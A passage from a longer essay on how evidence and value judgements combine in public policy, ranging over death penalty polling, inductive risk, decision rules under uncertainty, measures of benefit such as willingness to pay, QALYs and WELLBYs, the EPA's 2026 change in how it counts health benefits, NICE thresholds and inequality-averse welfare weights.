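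The pattern has lasted. In August 2026, Andy Cerda reported in *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* on a Pew survey in which 68% of Americans called the death penalty morally justified for murder and 59% said it did not deter serious crime. Because these figures add up to 127%, at least 27% must hold both views.

Retributivists, who think that murderers deserve to die, may still care about other facts. Thurgood Marshall, a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1972 that Americans fully informed about the death penalty would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". But Clarke, Lambert and Whitt point out that Marshall expected evidence to have little effect on retributivists. That may be too pessimistic, since a person who cares about desert has a strong reason to care whether the prisoner is guilty. In 1995, 20% of supporters told Gallup that they would turn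 against the death penalty if it were true that innocent people had been executed, though 74% said they would not. Support then fell from 80% in 1994 to 68% in 2001, amid reports of innocent people on death row. It has kept falling, and *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level* (Jeffrey Jones, 2026) reports that it was 49% in November, Gallup's first reading below half since 1971.

What people say they want also depends on the alternative they are offered. In May 2002, 72% of Americans told Gallup that they favoured the death penalty for murder, but only 52% preferred it to life in prison without parole. Some supporters may mainly want to be sure that a murderer never gets out. To them, whether a life sentence without parole really keeps murderers in prison would matter more than any estimate of deterrence.

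Underhill writes that after the 2012 review, states were left to decide on the death penalty "primarily on the basis of values". That is true as far as deterrence goes, but the committee also listed the risk of executing an innocent person, racial discrimination and cost as relevant, and it did not investigate them. States can collect evidence on all three.

### Do most disputes come down to predictions?

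The economist Milton Friedman thought that disputes like the one over retribution were the exception, at least in economics. In "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953), he suggested that disinterested citizens in the West, and especially in the United States, disagree about economic policy mainly because they predict different consequences. He thought economists could in principle resolve those disagreements, whereas people "can ultimately only fight" over differences in basic values. He gave the example of the minimum wage, where he believed both sides wanted everyone to earn a living wage and disagreed only about whether a legal minimum would help.

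If Friedman was right, people who make the same predictions should mostly favour the same policies. Economists are a good group to test this on because they can put numbers on their predictions. For *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (1998), Victor Fuchs, Alan Krueger and James Poterba asked specialists in labour and public economics at 40 leading American universities for their estimates of important economic quantities, their values and their opinions of various policies. The economists' policy positions followed their values more closely than their estimates, which is the opposite of what Friedman expected. But this is a correlation, and people can also adjust their values to fit their politics.

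Researchers can go further by correcting a person's belief and then checking whether their policy views change. Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin did this in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019), which covers seven survey experiments over 11 years. Non-Hispanic Americans overestimated how many immigrants there were. When the researchers told a randomly chosen group the true figure, its members lowered their estimates, but their attitudes to immigration hardly changed.

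Alberto Alesina, Armando Miano and Stefanie Stantcheva ran a larger study, *Immigration and Redistribution* (2023), with about 24,000 people in six rich countries. Americans on average put legal immigrants at 36% of the population; the true figure was about 10%. Merely getting people to think about immigrants before asking them about redistribution made them less willing to support it. Telling people the true number and origins of immigrants did not make them more supportive. Telling them how hard immigrants work increased support somewhat, but not enough to cancel out the effect of making them think about immigrants in detail.

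These results count against the hope that correct statistics will settle the immigration debate. They count less clearly against Friedman's claim, because correcting a belief tests it only if people's policy views depend on that belief. Someone who wants fewer immigrants because they fear losing their job or are attached to a national culture may not much care whether the immigrant share is 36% or 10%. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that people exaggerate the number because they already dislike immigration. If so, opponents asked at the start what would change their minds would have named other facts, or none.

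*How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), by Ilyana Kuziemko, Michael Norton, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva, reports an experiment in which the choice of fact made a large difference. The researchers gave thousands of Americans information about inequality and taxes. It made people much more concerned about inequality but only slightly changed the policies they wanted, partly because many did not trust the government to do anything useful about it. The estate tax was the exception. Support for it doubled when people learned how few estates pay it. Many opponents had apparently objected to the tax because they thought it fell on ordinary families.

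Friedman's claim should hold best for taxes, and Stantcheva tested it more directly there in *Understanding Tax Policy* (2021). In large surveys, Americans on the left and right made different predictions about what taxes do to the economy, as Friedman would have expected, but they also disagreed about whose gains matter most. Support for higher taxes on the rich was linked mainly to views about fairness, the benefits of redistribution and how the government would spend the money, and much less to predictions about economic harm. Stantcheva also showed some people short explanatory videos. Support for higher taxes on the rich rose among those who saw a video about who gains and who loses from taxes, and among those who saw one that also covered the economic costs. A video about the costs alone had little effect.

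Friedman seems to have been wrong about what most divides people over tax, though the doubled support for the estate tax shows that a factual mistake can still matter a great deal. He could answer that survey respondents are not the disinterested citizens he had in mind. But the economists in the 1998 survey were presumably more disinterested than most people, and their values still predicted their positions better than their estimates did.

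### How much proof to demand

The sorting procedure, in which both sides accept a forecast for the sake of argument, treats forecasts as free of value judgements. The philosopher Richard Rudner rejected that assumption in 1953, in "The Scientist *Qua* Scientist Makes Value Judgments". Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough, and Rudner argued that this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. They should want stronger evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

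Suppose a laboratory has to say whether a cheaper way of treating a city's water is safe. If it wrongly says "safe", people will fall ill, a harm the city values at £9 million. If it wrongly says "unsafe", the city will waste £1 million on the old treatment. If *p* is the probability that the new treatment is safe, the expected cost of saying "safe" is (1 − *p*) × £9 million, and the expected cost of saying "unsafe" is *p* × £1 million. "Safe" is therefore the better answer when *p* is above 90%. If another city values the same illness at £19 million, the threshold rises to 95%. A laboratory that is 93% sure the treatment is safe should therefore use the same evidence to tell the first city that it is safe and the second that it is not safe enough.

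Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything. The laboratory can report "93%" and let each city apply its own threshold. Jeffrey added that scientists could not choose the right threshold anyway, because they don't know how people will use the result. In *Managing Values in Science* (2024), the philosopher Eric Winsberg retells the argument using a faulty belt buckle, which may embarrass someone who wears the belt to class but kill someone who wears it on a mountain.

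Jeffrey's advice is good wherever scientists can follow it, but a probability also depends on earlier decisions. Rudner had already objected that reporting a probability of 93% means accepting that figure as right. Heather Douglas developed this objection in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000), using the example of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Researchers had fed it to rats, and several groups of pathologists later examined the same slides of the rats' livers and counted different numbers of tumours. Pathologists have to classify the slides before anyone can calculate a probability. If they call every doubtful slide cancerous, the government is more likely to regulate dioxin too strictly, and if they call them all harmless, people are more likely to get cancer.

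Douglas argues, more fully in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), that values may affect how much evidence scientists demand but must never replace the evidence. A pathologist may call a doubtful slide cancerous because missing a cancer would be worse than a false alarm, but should not do so just because she wants dioxin banned. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce, since pathologists with either motive might report the same count.

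Winsberg thinks that scientists can't separate out their values for somebody else to check or replace. If you ask an expert on trucks whether you have time to cross the road before one arrives, a "yes" combines a judgement about the truck's speed with a judgement about how bad it would be to be hit, and the expert may be unable to say how much each contributed. Winsberg does not deny that the two judgements are different. The point applies well to a climate model, whose builders made thousands of small choices. It is less worrying for the water laboratory, which can at least tell the city what threshold it used.

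### Deciding without choosing one theory

Another option is to stop asking researchers for a single answer. The economist Charles Manski, who served on the death penalty committee, has long criticised what he calls "incredible certitude", making exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can support. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), he argues that when several theories fit the data, researchers should report the full range of outcomes that the data and credible assumptions allow. A government can then choose a policy without first deciding which theory is true.

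Suppose two theories of sea-level rise fit the data equally well, and a city has to choose between a low sea wall and a high one. The table gives the total cost of building and flood damage:

| | If the sea rises a little | If the sea rises a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Low wall | £10 million | £50 million |
| High wall | £35 million | £40 million |

A city that wants to limit the worst possible cost will build the high wall, which costs at most £40 million, while the low wall could cost £50 million. Manski often favours a different rule, minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is how much more it costs than the best option would have cost, given how far the sea rises. The low wall's regret is zero if the sea rises a little and £10 million if it rises a lot. The high wall's regret is £25 million if the sea rises a little and zero if it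 rises a lot. A city that follows this rule will therefore build the low wall.

Both rules are reasonable, and the city can't choose between them using data alone. They guard against different things, so the choice is partly a value judgement. Manski's approach makes this judgement explicit, when it might otherwise have been hidden in somebody's choice of a theory. It doesn't remove Douglas's problem, because people still have to decide which assumptions are credible enough to use, and a narrow range can be as misleading as a single number.

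### When researchers share the data but not the answer

Researchers may also, without noticing, make choices that suit their politics. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, looked for signs of this in an earlier experiment that Breznau had helped to run. In that experiment, 158 researchers in 71 teams received the same survey data and the same question, whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Before analysing the data, they said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

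On the study's scale, where zero means that immigration has no effect on support for welfare, the average estimate was 0.014 for teams that favoured immigration and −0.019 for teams that opposed it. This small gap grew to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031, after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for differences between the teams, such as their disciplines and experience. A gap of that size is about the distance between the estimates ranked 16th and 63rd from the bottom out of 100. About two-thirds of it came from combinations of five choices, such as whether to count the immigrants already living in a country or the number arriving each year. Other participants graded the methods without knowing the results or which team had used them, and they gave lower marks to teams with strong views on either side than to moderate teams.

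The finding may not hold up. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but traced the result to what they call a coding error, which in effect excluded 80 estimates from four teams that did not fit the pattern. When they corrected it, the link with ideology was no longer statistically significant. According to a blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* (2026), they tried 84 versions of the analysis, and the link was significant only in the original and two close variants. Borjas and Breznau rejected the criticism in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) and stood by their conclusions.

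Only nine of the 71 teams opposed immigration, so the data could not show much about them. It is also unclear which result a team that favours immigration would want, since, as a commenter on the blog post observed, some libertarians like immigration partly because it might reduce support for welfare. For now, the claim that the teams' politics shaped their results is best treated as unproven.

The estimates clearly vary widely, and that matters for the sorting procedure whatever the cause. If two sides agree to accept "what the data show" about immigration and welfare, each may later find a defensible analysis that supports its position. They need to agree beforehand on the method as well as on the result that would change their minds.

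### When the evidence changes the question

Even excellent research can distort a decision if it answers a question few people were asking. Justin Parkhurst calls this "issue bias" in *The Politics of Evidence* (2017) and distinguishes it from "technical bias", the misuse of evidence, such as citing only the studies that suit one's case. Issue bias occurs when the evidence people produce or demand draws attention to some concerns at the expense of others, which can happen without anyone misreporting anything. The narrowing Kasy sees in development economics, with its enthusiasm for randomised experiments, is an example.

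The debate about deterrence is probably another example. Researchers have studied deterrence for decades, though only one in ten supporters gave it as a reason in 2001 and many opponents would not regard it as decisive either. It gets this attention partly because it looks like something statistics could settle.

In *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026), Manski finds something similar in two American reports on climate change from 2025. The National Academies asked whether greenhouse gases endanger Americans' health and welfare, and concluded that they do. They asked this because the Environmental Protection Agency's legal power to regulate the gases rested on a finding of danger it had made in 2009. But a yes-or-no answer does not show how strict the rules should be, and the report did not quantify the damage or discuss the cost of cutting emissions. A rival report for the Department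 of Energy stressed that cost and played down the damage. The scientific evidence that greenhouse gases do harm is much stronger than the case for playing it down, but Manski is right that an official choosing a policy needs to consider both the damage and the cost of cutting emissions.

In 2017 the Trump administration proposed ending federal funding for after-school programmes, arguing that there was no good evidence that they improved children's results. Underhill criticises this as an example of what she calls "ratcheting", when officials use evaluations of particular programmes as grounds to stop paying for a whole category. Some studies had found better results, but test scores were not the only reason for the programmes. Many parents use them because they need somebody to look after their children until they finish work. A study of test scores could not show whether the programmes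 met this need, and whether meeting it should count in their favour depends on what the government wants after-school programmes to achieve.

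## Deciding what counts as a benefit and whose benefits count

A study of after-school programmes could measure benefits by test scores, hours of childcare or what parents would pay for a place, and each measure might lead to a different conclusion. The same problem arises whenever a government compares costs with benefits. Economists and philosophers have proposed several general measures of benefit, and each depends on a view of what makes people better off.

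### Four measures of benefit

Most cost-benefit analysts value a benefit by willingness to pay, the largest sum people would give up to have it. If 1,000 commuters would each pay up to £50 a year for a faster bus, analysts value it at £50,000 a year. They estimate these sums from what people buy or from surveys.

They value safety in the same way. The value of a statistical life is what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, divided by the size of the reduction. Environmental economists Bryan Hubbell and Alan Krupnick give an example in Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. If people would pay an average of $10 to cut their risk by 1 in 100,000, the value is $1 million, because 100,000 of them would together pay that much to prevent one death among them. Nobody has to say what they would accept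 to die for certain. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has recently used a value of $12 million. Jana Milford, who has served on the agency's Science Advisory Board, explains in Issues in Science and Technology's *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* that such figures come from studies of the extra pay workers want for riskier jobs.

Willingness to pay is a good measure of benefit only if people are good judges of their own interests and a pound counts the same whoever offers it. Both assumptions can fail. Railton's dehydrated traveller would have paid for milk that would have made him worse. And someone who earns £10,000 a year can't offer as much for a safer road as someone who earns £100,000, however much both want to live. Governments usually avoid the worst consequence, which is valuing poorer people's lives less, by using one average figure for every life in the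 country. Most people would approve, but using one figure is a judgement about equality that overrides what individuals would pay.

Health services often measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health. To score a worse state, researchers may ask members of the public how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with, say, severe back pain. If the typical answer is seven, a year with that pain counts as 0.7 QALYs. A treatment that removes the pain for four years is then worth 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 QALYs, and one that gives a patient four more years of life with the pain is worth 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 QALYs.

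A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) counts equally for rich and poor patients, but the measure leaves out benefits other than health. It can also work against disabled people. Suppose a surgeon can give ten more years to one of two patients. One is in full health apart from the condition being treated, and the other also has a permanent disability that the public rates at 0.7 of full health. Saving the disabled patient yields 7 QALYs, compared with 10 for the other, though both may value those years equally. Partly because of this objection, American law has since 2010 barred Medicare, the public insurer for older people, from using a price per QALY to decide what to cover.

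The wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, measures more than health. Researchers ask people to rate how satisfied they are with their lives overall, from 0 to 10, and one WELLBY is a rise of one point for one person for one year. *Why public policy shouldn't be guided by master numbers* (Alexandrova, 2022) sets out the case for the WELLBY before criticising it. Advocates think that people take everything they care about into account when they answer, and they like that no outsider tells anyone how to rate their life. Alexandrova doubts that people balance all their values when they pick a number, or that researchers can reliably compare one person's 7 with another's.

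People who say they are content can still be badly off. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen cited a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. Sen did not take this to mean that the widows were healthier, because they had learned to expect little. People in their position might well say they are satisfied with their lives.

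Sen proposed looking instead at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as eating well, moving around or taking part in the life of their community. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but has the option to eat more. Researchers can't easily observe what people could have done, so they use proxies. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which Sen helped to design, combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per head. Somebody has to decide which capabilities matter and how much. Sen left that to public discussion, while the philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of ten. Without weights, the approach can't rank two projects when each is better for a different capability.

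### Two projects and three scores

Suppose a city can afford one of two projects, each of which costs £250,000 and has benefits that last a year. A noise barrier would shield 1,000 residents of a prosperous suburb from a motorway. A clinic would treat 200 people in a poorer district for chronic pain. The table multiplies the number of people by the average gain for each:

| Measure | Noise barrier | Pain clinic | Winner |
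|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | 1,000 × £700 = £700,000 | 200 × £1,500 = £300,000 | Barrier |
| QALYs | 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 | 200 × 0.1 = 20 | Clinic |
| WELLBYs | 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 | 200 × 0.4 = 80 | Barrier |

The barrier does badly on QALYs because most of what people dislike about traffic noise is not illness. Its lead on willingness to pay depends on the residents' incomes. If they were poorer and would pay only £250 each for the same quiet, the barrier would be valued at £250,000, less than the clinic. A councillor who cared about capabilities would ask other questions, such as whether the patients could go back to work or climb their own stairs.

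### Why measuring does not avoid the choice

The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues in *Social Science, Policy and Democracy* that officials cannot avoid this debate just by measuring how people are doing. Many official statistics cover the cost of living, poverty, inequality and wellbeing, which she considers thick concepts, like Putnam's example of cruelty. Nobody can measure them without first taking a view on what is good or bad about people's circumstances.

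Her main example is Britain's Consumer Prices Index, which weights each household by its share of total spending. Suppose a country has two households. The rich one spends £4,000 a month, and the prices of the things it buys rise by 2%. The poor one spends £1,000, and the prices of the things it buys rise by 10%. To buy the same things, they now need another £80 + £100 = £180 on top of their combined £5,000, so inflation is 3.6%. If the two households count equally, inflation is the average of 2% and 10%, which is 6%. The lower figure is better for tracking the country's total spending power, and the higher one for tracking how households are coping. British anti-poverty campaigners complained that the official index understated the inflation the poorest faced, and in 2022 the Office for National Statistics announced new measures, including one that counts every household equally.

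Measures of inequality involve similar choices. If one person's income rises from £10,000 to £20,000 and another's from £20,000 to £40,000, the ratio between their incomes stays the same but the gap doubles. A statistician who reports that inequality has not changed has judged that the ratio matters more than the gap.

The public reads the headline figure as "the cost of living", though the statistician could reply that the index is exactly what the technical manual describes. Anyone who wants a different index can do the arithmetic, but as Thoma points out, collecting prices is expensive. People whose concerns the official figure leaves out may have no figure of their own to cite, which Thoma considers a problem for democracy.

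### One number or several

Thoma adds that the more a statistic combines, the more there is to disagree about. Alexandrova similarly worries about a "master number", a single indicator of everything a policy achieves. She imagines a town deciding whether to fund a public library, which the data suggest would make residents better informed but worsen their mental health. An expert offers a WELLBY estimate that combines the two effects, which would let the town avoid discussing which matters more. But the residents who rated their satisfaction with life were not giving a considered view on how much an informed public is worth. Alexandrova would prefer the town to follow several indicators and argue openly about priorities when they conflict.

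Defenders of a common unit reply that governments make such trade-offs anyway, and make them badly when the trade-offs are hidden. Suppose a transport ministry spends £8 million for each death it prevents, while the health ministry turns down a screening programme that would prevent deaths for £1 million each. Moving £8 million from roads to screening would prevent eight deaths instead of one. Officials might not notice this if they never compare the two budgets in the same unit. The WELLBY's advocates add that imperfect evidence is better than none, and that it helps to know which policy does most for life satisfaction even if ministers also care about other things.

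This argument is strong when the benefits are nearly alike, such as preventing a death on the road and preventing a death from cancer. It is weaker for knowledge and mental health, because the disagreement there is largely about how much weight to give each. The town could get most of the advantages of both approaches by publishing the separate effects beside the total, along with the weights it used. A resident who thought knowledge deserved twice the weight could then recalculate the total.

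### Whose benefits count

Any total also depends on whose gains and losses it includes, which economists call the question of standing. The Green Book generally counts those of United Kingdom residents.

Whose benefits count can matter a great deal in climate policy, because a country's emissions do most of their damage outside its borders. Under President Obama, the American government counted damage worldwide. The first Trump administration counted only damage to the United States, and Hubbell and Krupnick note that the EPA left global benefits out of its main estimates when it replaced Obama's rules for power plants. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, compared the two approaches. At the same discount rate, a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted that year did about $50 of damage worldwide and about $7 in the United States.

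Suppose a rule would cut emissions by 10 million tonnes at a cost of $200 million. It would prevent $500 million of damage worldwide but only $70 million domestically, so it is worth having if global benefits count and should be dropped if only domestic benefits do. An analyst could use the same climate model to reach either answer. The EPA now avoids this choice by reporting changes in greenhouse gas emissions without putting any money value on them, as Resources for the Future notes in an article on the power-plant rules.

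Supporters of the domestic figure say that a government acts for the people who elect it and pay its taxes. Supporters of the global figure can agree that a government may help its own citizens first, but deny that it may ignore the harm its country does to others. Someone who cares only about Americans might also choose the global figure, hoping that other governments will do the same and cut emissions that harm Americans. That argument relies on a prediction about other governments, so evidence can support or weaken it.

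Much of the damage will fall on people who are not yet born. Nobody can ask them what they would pay or how satisfied they are, so analysts have to guess based on people alive now. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out a deeper difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A large policy changes who meets whom, and therefore which people are born. Most of those who live in a hotter world in 2150 would not have existed if governments had acted differently, so it is hard to say that the policy made them worse off. Parfit still thought that an outcome could be worse without being worse for any particular person.

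Cost-benefit analyses usually count animals' welfare only to the extent that people value it. Suppose a rule would give a million hens larger cages at a cost to egg buyers of £5 million, and the public would pay £3 million to know that the hens were better off. The rule fails if benefits are measured by willingness to pay. Someone who agrees with Bentham that what matters is whether an animal can suffer would also count the hens' own gain, but would then have to decide how much it is worth relative to the cost to egg buyers. Biologists can show that caged hens are in distress, but not how much that distress should count. A British law of 2022 set up a committee to report on whether ministers have paid proper attention to the welfare of sentient animals, including crabs and octopuses, but it does not set a monetary value on their suffering.

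### The EPA stops pricing cleaner air

Milford explains that, for decades, the EPA valued cleaner air in three steps. It modelled how much a rule would reduce the pollution people breathe, estimated how many deaths and illnesses this would prevent, and put a dollar value on preventing them. Much of the benefit came from reducing ozone and especially fine particles, which are no more than 2.5 micrometres across.

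On 15 January 2026 the agency published new emission limits for gas turbines, which generate power for the grid and for data centres. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) described the update as routine, but in it the agency announced that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone.

EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) explains why the agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health effects. The agency thinks its past figures gave the public "a false sense of precision". For smaller rules, it had multiplied the tons of pollution avoided by an average benefit per ton, though the harm a ton does depends on the weather and on how many people live nearby. It also thinks the estimates become less certain as the air gets cleaner, and wants to investigate whether to treat pollution below the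 national air-quality standards separately. It also notes that cuts in fine particles and ozone accounted for most of the benefits, even for rules aimed at other pollutants. The agency will still count tons of emissions, and plans to put a dollar value on the health effects again once it trusts its models. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026) reported that the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, told Congress in May that it was developing a more precise method.

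The old figures were indeed uncertain. EPA proposed stricter limits for turbines in 2024, and its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024) estimated the health benefits at either $195 million or $674 million. The 
proposal would have cost $166 million, and the pollution controls would have done some harm by releasing ammonia and carbon dioxide. After subtracting the costs and the harm, the agency estimated either a net loss of $58.7 million or a net gain of $340 million. Nobody could tell from those figures alone whether the proposal was a good idea.

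Krupnick and Hubbell, who worked at the EPA for 27 years according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), agree that the estimates are uncertain but don't think this is a reason to leave them out. They point out that the agency had published ranges for decades and that successive panels of outside experts had supported its methods. Costs are uncertain too, yet the agency still gives them in dollars. Hubbell and Krupnick also see no reason to ignore benefits that a rule was not aimed at. Congress set a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour in 1974 to save fuel, but the limit also prevented road deaths. Counting tons is not a substitute for estimating benefits, because the effect of a ton on health depends on who breathes it. Harvard's Salata Institute says that one can learn almost nothing about health from tons alone.

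Leaving a benefit out of a total gives the same result as entering it as zero. Suppose a rule costs $100 million and its health benefits could be anywhere between $50 million and $400 million. The net result is then between a loss of $50 million and a gain of $300 million. If the agency leaves the health benefits out, the total shows a loss of $100 million, which is outside that range. The omission hides the uncertainty by replacing a wide range with one figure that is almost certainly wrong. A letter to Zeldin published by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) makes the same point about health benefits: "what is certain is that they are not zero".

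The EPA's analysis of the turbine rule still describes asthma, lung disease and early death in words, and officials can take them into account. Hubbell and Krupnick accept that in many cases the law does not allow the agency to base its decision on the totals. But the totals shape how the public sees a rule. The Mississippi Free Press reports that the agency expected its 2024 carbon limits for power plants to cost industry $0.98 billion a year and bring $6.3 billion a year in health benefits. With no dollar value on the health benefits or on carbon, the totals would include only the cost.

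The omission probably made little difference to the turbine rule itself. The agency's yearly estimates for 2025 to 2032 add up to either a fall of about 765 tons or a rise of about 220 tons in emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants. The result depends on how many turbines of a newer type companies build. Later decisions matter far more. In February the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles, and in September it repealed much of the 2024 rule for power plants. *EPA Emissions Repeal* (Jones, 2026) reports that the agency put the savings from the power-plant repeal at about $310 billion.

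On 3 November, Neal Fann, Daniel Mork and Hubbell published their own estimates in Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*. Cars and power plants that burn less fuel also emit less of other pollutants, so repealing limits on greenhouse gases makes the air dirtier. Fann and colleagues estimated that the repeals for cars and power plants, combined with a planned weakening of other vehicle standards, would cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050. They valued the health benefits lost through the two repeals at about $780 billion. For power plants alone, the lost health benefits were more than double the savings the EPA had claimed. These forecasts come from critics of the policy and depend on assumptions, such as how quickly demand for electricity will grow. But even if the power-plant forecast is double the true figure, the lost health benefits would still exceed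 the claimed savings.

Part of this dispute is factual, because scientists can investigate whether fine particles kill people at levels below the national standard of 9 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Milford writes that under some past administrations the EPA assumed no benefit from going below 10. Since then, very large studies in the United States, Europe and Canada have linked fine particles to early death at lower levels too, with no apparent threshold. If there is a threshold at 10, a rule that cuts a city's level from 8 to 7 saves nobody. If there is no threshold and the rule prevents 30 deaths, its benefit is $360 million at the EPA's $12 million per life. The evidence favours there being no threshold, but if good evidence for one appeared, the critics would have to accept a much smaller benefit.

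No study of lungs could show that $12 million is the right price, that a benefit should count only if the rule was aimed at it, or how strong the evidence for a death must be before the death is counted alongside a company's costs. Rudner's argument about drugs and belt buckles applies to the question of evidence. An agency that demands near-certainty before it counts a death, but not before it counts a cost, has decided that it would rather undercount deaths than overcount them.

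### The price of a year of health in Britain

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which medicines to buy. For most medicines, it used to consider £20,000 to £30,000 an acceptable price for one extra QALY. By that standard, the pain clinic would have been good value at £12,500 per QALY and the noise barrier poor value at £50,000. In April 2026, the range rose to £25,000 to £35,000 (NICE, 2026). This was the first formal increase since NICE was founded in 1999, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*.

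Suppose a new medicine costs £16,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and gives each patient half a QALY more. The extra cost is £32,000 per QALY gained, which is above the old range but inside the new one. NICE evaluates around 70 medicines a year and recommends 91% of them. It expects the change to add three to five new medicines or uses a year.

The increase came out of a trade negotiation. President Trump had threatened tariffs on imported medicines, and the two governments reached an agreement in principle in December 2025 and published the full text on 2 April 2026. According to Carnall Farrar's *Agreement on Pharma Pricing Snapshot* (2026), British medicines can enter the United States free of tariffs until January 2029, and in return the NHS pays more for new medicines. Britain also promised to raise its spending on new medicines from about 0.3% of national income to 0.6%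 over ten years. Pulse Today cites an estimate that the deal will cost the NHS £3 billion a year. To carry out the deal, the government took away NICE's power to set the range. An article from Bangor University (2026) objects that NICE's independence had protected the NHS from spiralling costs.

Whether patients gain overall depends on what else the NHS could have done with the money. In 2015 Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York estimated that the NHS gained one QALY for roughly every £13,000 of extra spending. Giving the new medicine to 200 patients costs £3.2 million and gains 100 QALYs. At £13,000 each, the same money would have bought about 246 QALYs elsewhere in the NHS. A critic quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* makes the same argument and calls the change "bad news for NHS patients". Economists disagree about the York estimate, and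 better data could narrow that disagreement. If the Treasury pays for the medicines with new money, the loss falls on taxpayers or other public services instead.

Ministers could accept the York figure and still defend the agreement, because exports and jobs are also benefits and QALYs don't measure them. NICE says the new range is meant to help the life sciences industry and the wider economy. But a higher price per QALY is a poor way to count those benefits, because it applies to every new medicine, including those that do nothing for British industry, and it makes a trade concession look like a judgement about the value of health. Even if the Americans would have accepted nothing less, the government could have published the number of QALYs it expected the NHS to lose alongside the value of the exports it expected to protect.

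## Deciding how to weigh gains to different people

Once a government has decided what counts as a benefit and whose benefits to include, it has to combine them. The simplest way is to add them up, so that a pound counts the same whoever receives it. Economists who want to give more weight to gains for worse-off people use a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's income or wellbeing into a single score.

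### A formula for inequality aversion

The most common version is the isoelastic social welfare function:

S = (1/(1 − ε)) × Σ yᵢ^(1 − ε)

Here S is the score, yᵢ is the income of person *i*, and Σ means adding up the terms for everyone. Epsilon (ε) is inequality aversion, which sets how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone worse off. When ε is above 1, yᵢ^(1 − ε) shrinks as income grows, but 1/(1 − ε) is negative, so a higher income still raises the score.

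To rank policies, officials mostly need to know how much one extra pound adds to S. For someone with income *y*, it adds y^(−ε). Dividing this by the figure for some reference income *r* gives the person's welfare weight:

weight = (r/y)^ε

A pound that goes to someone on half the reference income counts double if ε is 1 and four times as much if ε is 2.

When ε is 0, every weight is 1 and S is total income. When ε is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists add up the logarithms of incomes instead, which keeps the same rule for weights. A 10% rise in income then counts the same for a cleaner as for a surgeon. As ε becomes very large, the weight on the poorest person far exceeds all the others, until only that person's income matters.

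These settings roughly match well-known positions in moral philosophy. Bentham wanted the greatest total happiness, which suggests simple addition. But he also believed that an extra pound brings less happiness to the rich, so a follower working with incomes will choose an ε above 0. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. A very large ε gives nearly the same ranking, though Rawls wrote about the basic institutions of a society and gave equal liberties and fair opportunity precedence over income.

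Parfit described a third position, the priority view, in his 1991 lecture "Equality or Priority?". On this view, a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off the recipient is, but benefits to better-off people still count. Bentham would give a pound to a poor person rather than a rich one because it would do the poor person more good. Someone who holds the priority view would favour the poor person even if the pound would do both of them equal good.

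### The two programmes with weights

In the earlier example, programme A brings £3 million to households on £40,000 a year and programme B brings £2 million to households on £10,000. Suppose the council adopts a reference income of £30,000 and the Green Book's exponent of 1.3. A pound then counts (30,000/40,000)^1.3 = 0.69 for A's households and (30,000/10,000)^1.3 = 4.17 for B's. The table shows the weighted gains for this and other values of ε:

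| ε | Programme A | Programme B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £3.00 million | £2.00 million | A |
| 0.5 | £2.60 million | £3.46 million | B |
| 1 | £2.25 million | £6.00 million | B |
| 1.3 | £2.06 million | £8.34 million | B |
| 2 | £1.69 million | £18.00 million | B |

The weights are exact only for small gains. Households in B gain 5% of their income, and the last of those pounds counts for slightly less than the first, so the full formula gives B about £8.1 million when ε is 1.3.

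Programme A delivers one and a half times as many pounds as programme B, so B wins if a pound to its households counts more than one and a half times as much as a pound to A's. B's households have a quarter of the income of A's, so a pound to them counts 4^ε times as much, which exceeds 1.5 when ε is above about 0.29. A councillor with an ε of 0.2 therefore votes for A and one with an ε of 0.4 votes for B, though both accept the same facts about the programmes.

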